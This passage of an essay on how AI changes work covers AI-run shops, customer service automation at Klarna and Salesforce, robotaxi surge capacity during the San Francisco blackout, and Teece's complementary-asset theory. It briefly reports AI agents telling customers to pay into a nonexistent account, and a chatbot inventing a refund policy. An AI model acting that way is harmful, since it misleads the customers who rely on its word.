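Robotaxis automate the physical task and leave people to do the work around it, whereas experiments with AI-run shops give the manager's job to AI and the physical work to people. In *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the products, set prices and answered customers in the office chat system. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs to ask for physical help, such as restocking, at an hourly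 fee.

The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase six months later, with newer models and better tools. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Other AI agents acted as its chief executive and as a maker of branded goods. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London. The chief executive was little use because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Humans still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved purchases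 and rescued the agents from bad deals, including one that would have broken a 1958 law against trading in onion futures.

Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Luna also decides on stock and prices, while the clerks greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

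By September the balance had fallen to $60,000. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers and had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood by. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a worker to pick it up. The same worker still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

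In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so only after it was reminded of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs had similar results with a café it opened in Stockholm and put Google's Gemini in charge of. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity, internet, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes failed to order bread. In about a month, it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, although some of the spending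 was for setup.

These are small demonstrations with no ordinary human-run shop for comparison, and a shop can lose money for many reasons. Most of the failures were in judgement and memory, which newer models may fix. None of the agents was held up by its inability to do physical work, since each could pay people or ask Andon Labs to get it done.

### AI that directs workers

If an AI system can hire people, its lack of a body matters less. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, build on this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), arguing that once AI can do all cognitive work, physical production could grow extremely fast, in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

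At the boiler company, for example, training a technician takes years, largely because the technician has to learn how to diagnose faults and what to do about them. If a program could see the boiler through a phone camera and explain each step, someone with a few weeks of training might do many of the repairs. More people could then do the work, perhaps including the company's former booking clerks. In the weak-link model, AI would be increasing the supply of the scarce task as well as the abundant ones.

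A tenfold rise is harder to believe for the economy as a whole. Better instructions don't make concrete set faster or give a factory more machines. Some physical jobs need strength and manual skill, and some, such as work on gas pipes, need a licence. If workers became much more productive, equipment, materials or electricity would run short instead. Luna's instructions about the coaster also show that the AI has to understand the room it is managing. Current models are weak at this, but Forethought's argument is about much better ones.

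This stage would probably be good for physical workers in the short run, since they would be the scarce input. But it would be bad for skilled ones whose pay depends on knowledge that an AI system could give to anybody.

### Robots that build robots

In Forethought's second stage, robots replace human manual labor. Factories full of robots would make more robots and factories, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and full automation of cognitive work, the system could double in size about once a year. If it doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years and about 1,000-fold in ten. In the third stage, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

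Robot numbers are growing far more slowly than that. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the stock doubles every eight years. Most of these machines are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoid robots, which might do more varied work, are still rare, with worldwide shipments of about 13,000 in 2025 according to the research firm Omdia. Forethought's forecast depends on AI that does not exist yet, so these figures do not refute it, but the base is small. Humanoid shipments would have to double more than six times to reach a million a year.

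Mines open slowly, which could eventually limit the supply of materials for robots. The International Energy Agency has found that major mines took over 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Bulk metals would not be a constraint for years, though particular parts, such as magnets made with rare earths, might be. Ten million humanoids of 70 kilograms each would weigh 700,000 tonnes, while the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. After ten more doublings, there would be about 10 billion robots weighing some 700 million tonnes, and mines and steel mills would have to grow as fast as the number of robots.

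Factories are a more immediate problem. For the system to double in a year, everything in it has to double, including the plants that make motors, chips and machine tools and the power stations that supply them. Forethought's estimate assumes that robots can do all the work in this chain. If people still have to do a few essential steps, a shortage of people soon limits the growth in robots, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

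Whether robots can do every step depends largely on dexterity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human hands rely on a rich sense of touch, and that companies training robots on videos of people at work are not collecting the data that matters. If so, better language models alone won't solve the problem. Engineers can avoid some of it in a new factory by designing parts that a clumsy gripper can assemble. They can't do the same for the millions of old houses that already have boilers, so robots could become common in factories well before they threaten the technician's job.

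## Customer service

Every business needs customer service, including those that run on AI. Robotaxi passengers leave phones in the car and dispute fares, and customers of Anthropic's office shop repeatedly pressed its AI shopkeeper for discounts. Customer service is therefore an operational complement, like a depot. But answering a boiler company's phone, unlike repairing a boiler, takes only conversation and access to the company's records. AI can't replace a depot, but it already answers most routine customer questions at some companies, so customer service may slow displacement less as models improve.

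If AI agents can do the work of a call centre, both workers and established firms lose some protection. People who answer calls may lose their jobs. New companies used to need a call centre before they could serve millions of people. If they can rent an AI agent instead and pay by the conversation, they can challenge established rivals sooner.

### What happens when a customer makes contact

Companies call each phone call, chat or email a contact. Where a company uses AI, software first identifies what the customer wants and sends the contact to an AI agent or a person, a step known as routing. A customer who asks when the technician is coming can go to the AI, but one whose boiler has broken down three times since the last repair should probably go to a person.

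How much of a customer's problem an AI agent can solve depends on the model and on what the company lets it see and change. An agent that can only read the help pages can explain how to cancel a visit, while one with access to the booking system can cancel it. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant in early 2024. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the assistant recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, it couldn't at first tell people why Klarna had refused them a service. A smarter model alone might not fix that, because the assistant needs access to the reason and permission to reveal it.

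When the AI fails, it hands the customer over to a person. Little is lost if that person can see the conversation so far. Otherwise, the customer has to explain everything again, and the call may take longer than it would have without the AI.

Some customers come back because the answer they got was wrong or did not solve their problem. Air Canada's chatbot once made up a refund policy, and the airline had to compensate the customer who believed it. A company that counts only finished chats would have recorded that one as a success, so repeat contacts are a better measure.

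### How much work the AI saves

Suppose the boiler company gets 100 contacts a day, which take its staff an average of six minutes each, or 600 minutes in all. An AI agent resolves the 70 easiest, which used to take four minutes each. That saves 280 minutes, so human work falls by 47%, not 70%. The other 30 contacts still take 320 minutes, or nearly 11 minutes each. In general, the share of work saved is the share of contacts that the AI resolves multiplied by how long those contacts took relative to the average, which here is 0.7 × 4/6.

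Customers who call back reduce the saving, and so does growth in the number of contacts.

| Case | Minutes of human work | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 600 | – |
| AI resolves 70 contacts | 320 | 47% |
| Ten of those 70 customers call back, for 4 minutes each | 360 | 40% |
| The ten are annoyed and take 8 minutes each | 400 | 33% |
| The same, with 25% more contacts overall | 500 | 17% |

Quicker service will probably increase the number of contacts, since people who would not wait on hold for a small problem may ask about it in a chat. Customers may also get AI to deal with companies for them. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, and its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) presents the assistant as a way to hand over such chores. People who can delegate a complaint will probably complain more often, although companies'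 own AI may handle much of the increase.

Later improvements in the AI also save more labour per contact than early ones. Suppose a better model resolves another 15 contacts, which each took people eight minutes, twice as long as each of the first 70. This saves another 120 minutes and cuts human work (ignoring callbacks) to 200 minutes, 67% below where it started. A company that goes from resolving 70% of contacts by AI to resolving 85% therefore needs far fewer people.

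### From suggesting replies to resolving cases

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (working paper 2023, journal version 2025), studied an earlier stage of this technology among about 5,200 customer support workers at a software company. An AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more issues an hour. Novices gained around 30%, while the most experienced workers gained little. The tool had learned from past chats which replies worked, so it passed on the habits of the best workers to new ones.

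A company whose staff resolve 15% more issues an hour needs 13% fewer hours to resolve the same number. That is much less than the 47% reduction in the example, where the AI deals with customers on its own.

In mid-2025 researchers at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, used a benchmark called CRMArena-Pro to test AI agents working alone on simulated business tasks, including customer service. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, but only about 35% when they had to find out more over several exchanges. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are out of date, but the gap is still informative because customers seldom describe their problem fully in the first message.

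Salesforce has since made a large investment in agents that work alone, agreeing in June 2026 to buy Fin, formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce 2026). Fin's AI agent handles complex queries from start to finish by chat, email and phone, using a model that Fin built for customer support. Salesforce says this model resolves a larger share of queries than the top general models do.

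Resolution rates can overstate how many problems an AI agent solves. When Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolved, it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help, so a customer who gave up in frustration could count as a success. At the median US wage for customer service workers in 2024, about $20.60 an hour, a four-minute contact costs $1.37 in pay alone. At 99 cents, the AI was cheaper than an American worker, but not necessarily cheaper than a worker in a country with much lower wages.

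### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human customer service agents. The share price of the world's largest call-centre operator slumped in response, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*.

In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats, satisfied customers as well as people did, and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. The agents it replaced worked for outside suppliers. Klarna had needed 3,000 of them on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The AI therefore took two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a third of the agents. We would expect such a gap from the example above, though some of the agents may also have handled calls or emails.

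In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers would always be able to reach a person. The change was small, though many news outlets reported it as a reversal. Ivanova reported that the pilot had two freelance agents, working from home on their own schedules. Siemiatkowski hoped that people like them would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna still hired through suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna was therefore mostly planning to replace suppliers' agents with freelancers. The assistant continued to handle about 1.3 million errands a month, which Siemiatkowski equated with the work of 800 people. That comes to about six minutes of a person's work per errand.

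Klarna told investors that by November 2025 its assistant was resolving 81% of chats, doing the work of 853 agents and saving $58 million a year. Klarna calculated the saving from what it would have cost for people to handle the same requests by chat. If it used the average cost of a human chat, the saving is overstated, because the assistant takes the easier questions. Active customers had also grown 32% in a year, to 114 million, so much of the assistant's extra work may have come from growth rather than from further cuts in human agents.

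Klarna's costs fit this reading. The trade publication CX Dive reported that customer service costs per transaction fell 40%, from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 two years later. But the total bill for customer service and operations fell only 11%, from $57 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $51 million in the first quarter of 2025.

Siemiatkowski has since described a two-level service, CX Dive reported in February 2026. AI answers the easy questions, and human help becomes a "VIP experience", partly staffed by enthusiastic customers who log in to earn extra money. He compared this to furniture, where factory production made people value craftsmen's work more. In a Gartner survey in early 2025, 54% of respondents did trust human agents more than AI to recommend a product or service, while 32% trusted AI more. But the furniture comparison is not very reassuring for workers, because craftsmen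 now make only a small share of the world's chairs.

Klarna's workforce also shrank, from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in September 2025. Those figures never included its customer service agents, who worked for suppliers, though commentators often cite the decline as evidence about customer service. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% leave each year. But he expects to keep the employees who deal with large retailers such as Nike, where the business depends on relationships.

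Siemiatkowski also says that nobody lost a job to the assistant, because the suppliers moved their agents to other clients. That may be true of 700 people in 2024, but if the other clients all automate the same kinds of contact within a few years, the suppliers will have nowhere to move their agents.

### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

At the end of July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said that an AI bot it had introduced to answer simple inquiries had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that members had told the union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. Within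 weeks the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised. One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test the bot's answers, chose not to return.

Even the bank's own figure doesn't seem to justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours in total, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would make all of them unnecessary only if each call took up 51 minutes of paid time. At ten minutes a call, the saving would be about nine jobs. The bank may have counted other savings as well, but a manager who treats a drop in calls as a drop in work can easily cut too many jobs.

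The union also helped bring about the reversal, since its members on the phones could contradict the bank and it could complain to a tribunal. Without those advantages, the bank might have kept using overtime until people got used to it. The bank has not given up on AI, and it signed a multiyear partnership with OpenAI around the same time.

Salesforce made much larger cuts, and they appear to have lasted. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling around half of its customer conversations. The company said it had stopped filling vacancies in support and moved hundreds of people to other jobs, such as sales.

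Salesforce's 44% cut is large for an AI that handles half of the conversations. If the AI took the easiest half, we would expect human work to fall by less, as it did at Klarna. Either the AI was taking contacts nearly as hard as the average, or some of the cuts had other causes. Salesforce sells the same kind of AI agent to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to credit the software.

*Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the June 2026 layoffs also affected the team behind Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product. Two weeks later the company launched Help Agent, a version meant to be simpler to set up (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*). Salesforce presumably saw setup as an obstacle for its clients. Firms that found it too hard to connect an AI agent to their records may now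 find it easier. If so, some of the delay in displacing customer service workers will disappear without any change in the underlying model.

### What service managers report

Case studies overrepresent companies that like publicity or get into trouble, so surveys are a useful check. The consultancy Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service managers in October 2025. Only 20% reported cutting staff because of AI, while 55% reported serving more customers with stable staffing. The survey also found that 42% of organisations were hiring for new jobs, such as designing the AI's conversations.

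Gartner (2026) published more results from the survey in April. This time the headline was that 85% of managers were giving human agents more responsibilities, but 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI through the first quarter of 2027, and 63% were letting frontline staff numbers fall as people left. The 63% is hard to reconcile with the 20%. Some managers may have only just started to leave vacancies open, and others may not have attributed the reduction to AI. Either way, most of these teams were on course to shrink, which is easy to miss in a summary that stresses how few layoffs there were.

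The added responsibilities are consistent with the contact-mix example. Once AI handles the simple questions, agents are left with longer and harder conversations. That may justify higher pay for experienced agents, but new agents lose the easy calls they used to learn on.

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The announcement gives no method for this forecast, and Gartner sells advice to the managers whose teams are at stake. The prediction would also be easy to meet, since it doesn't specify how many people a company must rehire, and Klarna's two freelancers might have been enough. Gartner also observed that most of the recent cuts had more to do with the wider economy than with automation alone. This is more useful than the forecast, because it makes both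 the cuts and any later rehiring weaker evidence about AI.

### Employment in call centres

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected that the number would fall by 5%, or about 150,000 jobs, by 2034. If human work fell by 47% across the occupation, as in the example, the loss would be about 1.3 million jobs. The bureau bases its projections largely on past trends, so they are likely to miss a sudden improvement in AI.

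The bureau also expected about 340,000 openings a year, equal to 12% of the workforce, all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. If employers stopped hiring, employment would fall by 47% in five years without any layoffs. Individual call centres could shrink even faster, since their workers also leave for jobs at other call centres. The people who would have applied for the vacancies would lose out, but layoff counts would not include them.

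Offshore call centres are harder to judge. The Philippines is one of the largest providers, and its industry association reported about 1.82 million workers in outsourced business services in 2024, up from 1.7 million in 2023. Revenue rose from $35.5 billion to $38 billion. These figures include back-office work such as bookkeeping. Both grew by about 7%, so there was no sign yet that revenue per worker was rising. However, most clients were only starting to let AI resolve cases alone in 2024.

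A large fall in customer service employment would hurt the Philippines more than the United States. When an American company automates its calls, the savings go to its owners and perhaps its customers, most of whom live outside the Philippines, while Filipino workers lose wages they would have spent in Manila or Cebu. Suppliers can try to keep the difficult contacts that AI leaves behind, but there are fewer of those, and a client such as Klarna may prefer to hire its own people for them.

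## Disasters, outages and other surges in demand

A cold snap can break hundreds of boilers in one night. A boiler company that normally gets 100 contacts a day might then get 1,000 before lunch. Surge capacity is the reserve a business keeps, or can call on, for days like this. A company can go without it for most of the year and look efficient, and automation makes going without it more tempting because an average day needs fewer people.

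A small remote team can normally look after many customers because the customers' problems are unrelated and tend to come at different times. A storm or a blackout gives everyone the same problem at once, and it may also cut the phone and data links that the team uses. For example, a robotaxi that is unsure when to cross at a dark traffic light has to ask a remote worker, whereas a taxi driver can decide alone.

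### How many helpers a surge needs

The number of people needed equals the number of cars, times how often each car sends a help request, times how long each request takes. Waymo does not publish enough data to fill in this formula, so the figures here are only illustrative.

| Situation, with 1,500 cars | Help each car needs | Helpers busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 minute every 4 hours | 6.25 |
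| Blackout | 3 minutes every 10 minutes | 450 |
| Blackout, with cars that ask less often | 3 minutes every hour | 75 |

Seven helpers are only just enough on the ordinary day. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula implies that 70% of cars would wait, and that the average delay over all cars would be nearly a minute. With ten helpers, one car in eight would wait, and the average delay would be two seconds. Three extra helpers are therefore enough to handle normal variation in demand, but the blackout raises the workload 72-fold.

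Suppose the company has 70 helpers, all available for this city. They can help 23 cars a minute, so each car gets a turn about every 64 minutes. It spends seven of those minutes driving, three getting help and 54 waiting. At any moment, about 1,270 of the 1,500 cars are waiting in the queue, though nothing in them has broken.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote assistance agents to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply.

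For the first five hours this caused little trouble. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., so agents took longer to reply and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had begun recalling some cars at around 3 p.m. because the power had also failed at its own facilities.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Many accounts wrongly report this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 of Waymo's cars drove there during those hours. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

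The stalled cars took up the time of dispatchers who were already busy. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, reports that 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Calls to the fire department rose 58%. Most of the calls were unrelated to Waymo, but dispatchers also had to call the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

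A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown. SFMTA identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved buses or trams stuck behind Waymo cars, one of them for 41 minutes.

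Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking riders. Suspending service does not clear the streets, because each car still has to get to a depot or a parking space. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have stopped as soon as the cars got into difficulty. Waymo said at a later hearing that it had delayed because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return also proved too optimistic.

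Too few agents may not have been the whole problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout disrupted cellular networks, and experts suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote team. According to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this at the time, but in its filing to the regulator the company blamed the number of requests. Extra agents can't help a car that has no connection, while a car that needs less advice copes better in either case.

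### What Waymo and the regulators changed

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2, 2026, and the company apologised and described its fixes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who said that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. This is like moving from the second row of the table above towards the third or beyond, and Waymo can do it without hiring anyone.

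Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no number for the extra staff, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisors and company representatives discussed paying a firm such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already on the streets, to help stalled cars. The head of the city's emergency department complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo agreed that roadside assistance should not be their job.

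State law now sets some of the standards that the company missed in December. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a requirement that companies answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Under the same rules, local officials can order companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or the weather in which it operates.

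Limits on fleet size could slow robotaxis more than the cost of answering the phone. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the number of cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, want extra permit conditions for large fleets. If regulators agree, a company may have to prove that it can handle an earthquake with twice as many cars before it doubles its fleet.

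### Two storms in November 2026

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco during the morning commute. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of a spouting manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere reported spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times, and said he could no longer get through to support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

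Waymo followed the storm for hours and reduced its operations before pausing its whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The pause came about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car blocked its lane. The December fix was for dark traffic lights, but these cars had run into deep water. Engineers can prepare cars for the kinds of disaster they have already seen, but the next kind will still produce a burst of requests that people have to answer.

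Waymo acted earlier than it had in the blackout when it paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast severe storms and the year's highest tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) notes that the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel that week. Waymo had also paused service for a flash-flood warning days after the blackout, Slashdot reported.

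A pause costs a taxi company some fares, and few people would suffer if a robotaxi service shut for a few days a year. Human-run services also cut back in emergencies, as the city's trains and trams did during the blackout. But a company needs warning to pause in time, and an earthquake gives almost none. Pausing also doesn't work for businesses such as power companies and insurers, whose customers need them most in a disaster.

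### Power companies borrow crews

American power companies have long used mutual aid to handle surges in demand for repair crews. A company that expects a storm asks others, usually through a regional group, for crews they can spare. The crews drive in with their own trucks, and the requesting company pays their costs. About 67,000 workers helped restore power after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, more than 50,000 workers from at least 41 states and Canada did so.

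Borrowing crews from other states is much cheaper than keeping 50,000 people idle in the Carolinas. It works because storms are regional, so Ohio has crews to spare when Georgia does not, and because the damage lasts for days, so a crew that arrives two days after the storm still has plenty to repair. A robotaxi company has to help its cars within minutes, before a traffic jam spreads. It can already share remote agents between cities, but a reserve shared with local rivals would be less useful because they would all need it at the same time.

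AI has mostly changed how utilities use their crews. Models that learn from past storms predict where lines will fall, so companies can request help earlier. Drones photograph the damage, and software identifies broken poles in the pictures. Networks also have more automatic switches that route power around a fault. Duke Energy, which serves about eight million customers, credits such switches with preventing more than a million customer outages in a year. However, much of this switching relies on conventional control software rather than modern AI.

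None of these tools repairs downed power lines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 125,000 power-line workers and expects the number to grow by about 7% in the decade to 2034. Storms are only one reason for that growth, since the country is also building new lines.

### Insurers hire temporary adjusters

After a hurricane, an insurer may receive more claims in a week than it usually gets in a year. It brings in catastrophe adjusters, who travel from disaster to disaster inspecting damage. Most are independent, and they usually earn a fee for each claim. Many states issue temporary licences so that adjusters from elsewhere can start work quickly.

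Hurricane Ian led to more than 700,000 insurance claims in Florida in 2022. If each claim needed a visit and an adjuster could make three visits a day, handling them all in 60 days would take about 3,900 adjusters. Much of this work is judgement and paperwork, so AI can reduce it more than it can reduce power line repairs.

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system that handles claims for food spoiled in power cuts. For claims of up to 500 Australian dollars, seven AI agents check the customer's cover, the weather and signs of fraud in under five minutes, and then a person decides whether to pay. Allianz says these claims now take less than a day instead of several, a reduction of 80%. Many of them arrive together after a storm, so the system reduces the peak workload as well as the average. An insurer can also run many extra copies of a program for one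 afternoon, while no call centre can add that many trained staff for so short a time.

Claims for spoiled food are among the easiest to settle. A claim for a house that has lost its roof may depend on whether wind or floodwater did the damage, because many policies cover only one of them. Photographs help, but large disputed claims will probably still require site visits for some time to come. Repair prices also rise after a disaster, an effect insurers call demand surge, because many people need the same builders and materials at once. Once AI handles the paperwork, homeowners may get their money sooner but wait just as long for a roof, because the supply of builders will limit the pace of repairs.

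The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of claims adjusters and examiners, about 350,000, to fall by around 5% by 2034. The 3,900 people in the Hurricane Ian example would be just over 1% of the occupation, so catastrophes would protect only a small part of it even if they kept all of those people in work.

### AI as part of the emergency response

AI also makes some surges smaller or easier to foresee. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, the average error in Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths was less than half that of the US government's main global model. More accurate forecasts can help utilities send crews to the right state and robotaxi companies decide when to pause service. In the first two months of a 2023 trial in California, software that monitors wildfire cameras spotted 77 fires before anyone had called 911. Firefighters still have to put the fires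 out, but fewer are needed when a fire is small.

These gains depend on power and communications. An AI agent can answer thousands of phone calls at once, but customers without a phone signal can't reach it. Good hurricane forecasts don't help with earthquakes or substation fires, which would happen while a robotaxi fleet's cars were on the road.

### A cost or a barrier?

Surge capacity looks more like a cost than a barrier. Suppose the robotaxi company with 70 helpers recruits another 380 on call to reach the 450 it needs in a blackout. They have other jobs, and the company pays each $30 an hour for 60 hours a year, including practice drills. That comes to $684,000 a year, or about three cents a ride at Waymo's February rate of 400,000 rides a week. Retainers and software would add to that, but the total would still be small.

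Bringing in extra staff quickly is harder. In December, Waymo's requests went from manageable to overwhelming in less than an hour, so on-call staff would have had to log in within minutes, and many of them might have lost power too. A company can reduce that risk by recruiting in several regions. Retrieving cars requires people on site, but tow-truck firms under contract can do most of this work. None of these measures requires an invention, and a company that has to satisfy a regulator would probably have them in place within a year or so.

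The number of jobs the reserve protects depends on how the company staffs it. If Waymo's 3,000 cars do the work of about 5,000 full-time drivers, 1,500 cars do the work of 2,500. If the law required the company to keep 450 helpers at their desks around the clock, it would need about 1,900 employees, which would erase most of the saving in labour. The on-call reserve works 22,800 hours a year, equivalent to 11 full-time jobs, so any company that is free to choose will keep its helpers on call instead.

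Surge capacity therefore does little to keep people in work. It can delay a new company for longer, especially a small one with no staff in other cities to call on, or one that needs a regulator's permission to grow.

Automation may also deplete an unplanned reserve of workers. Mutual aid works because utilities employ line crews for everyday repairs, and a bank can ask its team leaders to answer the phones because it still employs people who know how. A company that automates this everyday work loses the people it would have called on in a crisis. During the November pauses, Bay Area riders could still book a human driver through Uber or Lyft. If most of those drivers leave for other work, the next pause will be much harder on the city, and regulators will have more reason to insist that robotaxis keep running in bad weather.

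## The assets that established firms already own

When a boiler fails, its owner usually calls the company that serviced it last year. That company knows the boiler's history, holds a licence to work on gas and has a van nearby. A new rival may have better booking software, but it has to build or buy these other assets before it can take the job. Such assets can keep an established firm in business long after its software has fallen behind, though they may do little to protect its staff's jobs.

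### Why inventors often lose to their followers

In 1973 the British company EMI, better known for its records, began selling the CAT scanner in the United States. The machine uses X-rays to show cross-sections of the body. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, sets out a theory of why this happens so often. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives a full account of the scanner.

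EMI's scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. Their engineers could copy the main features of an EMI scanner once it was on the market, and GE was taking orders by 1976. Technicare led the market by 1978, and GE soon overtook it. Godfrey Hounsfield, the EMI engineer who invented the scanner, shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. The same year, the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. EMI was also hurt by a US rule introduced in 1977 that made hospitals seek approval for such expensive equipment and severely cut the market, though GE and Technicare faced the same rule.

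In Teece's theory, the inventor's profit depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on who owns the other assets that it needs. Patents rarely prevent copying, because rivals can often design around them. Trade secrets work for a few products, such as the syrup in Coca-Cola, and know-how that nobody has written down is harder to copy than a published formula. Teece divides the other assets, which he calls complementary assets, into three types:

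- Generic assets suit many products. A factory that makes running shoes can use ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping depends on trucks, but a trucking company can cheaply switch to other loads.
- Co-specialised assets depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops needed cars with rotary engines.

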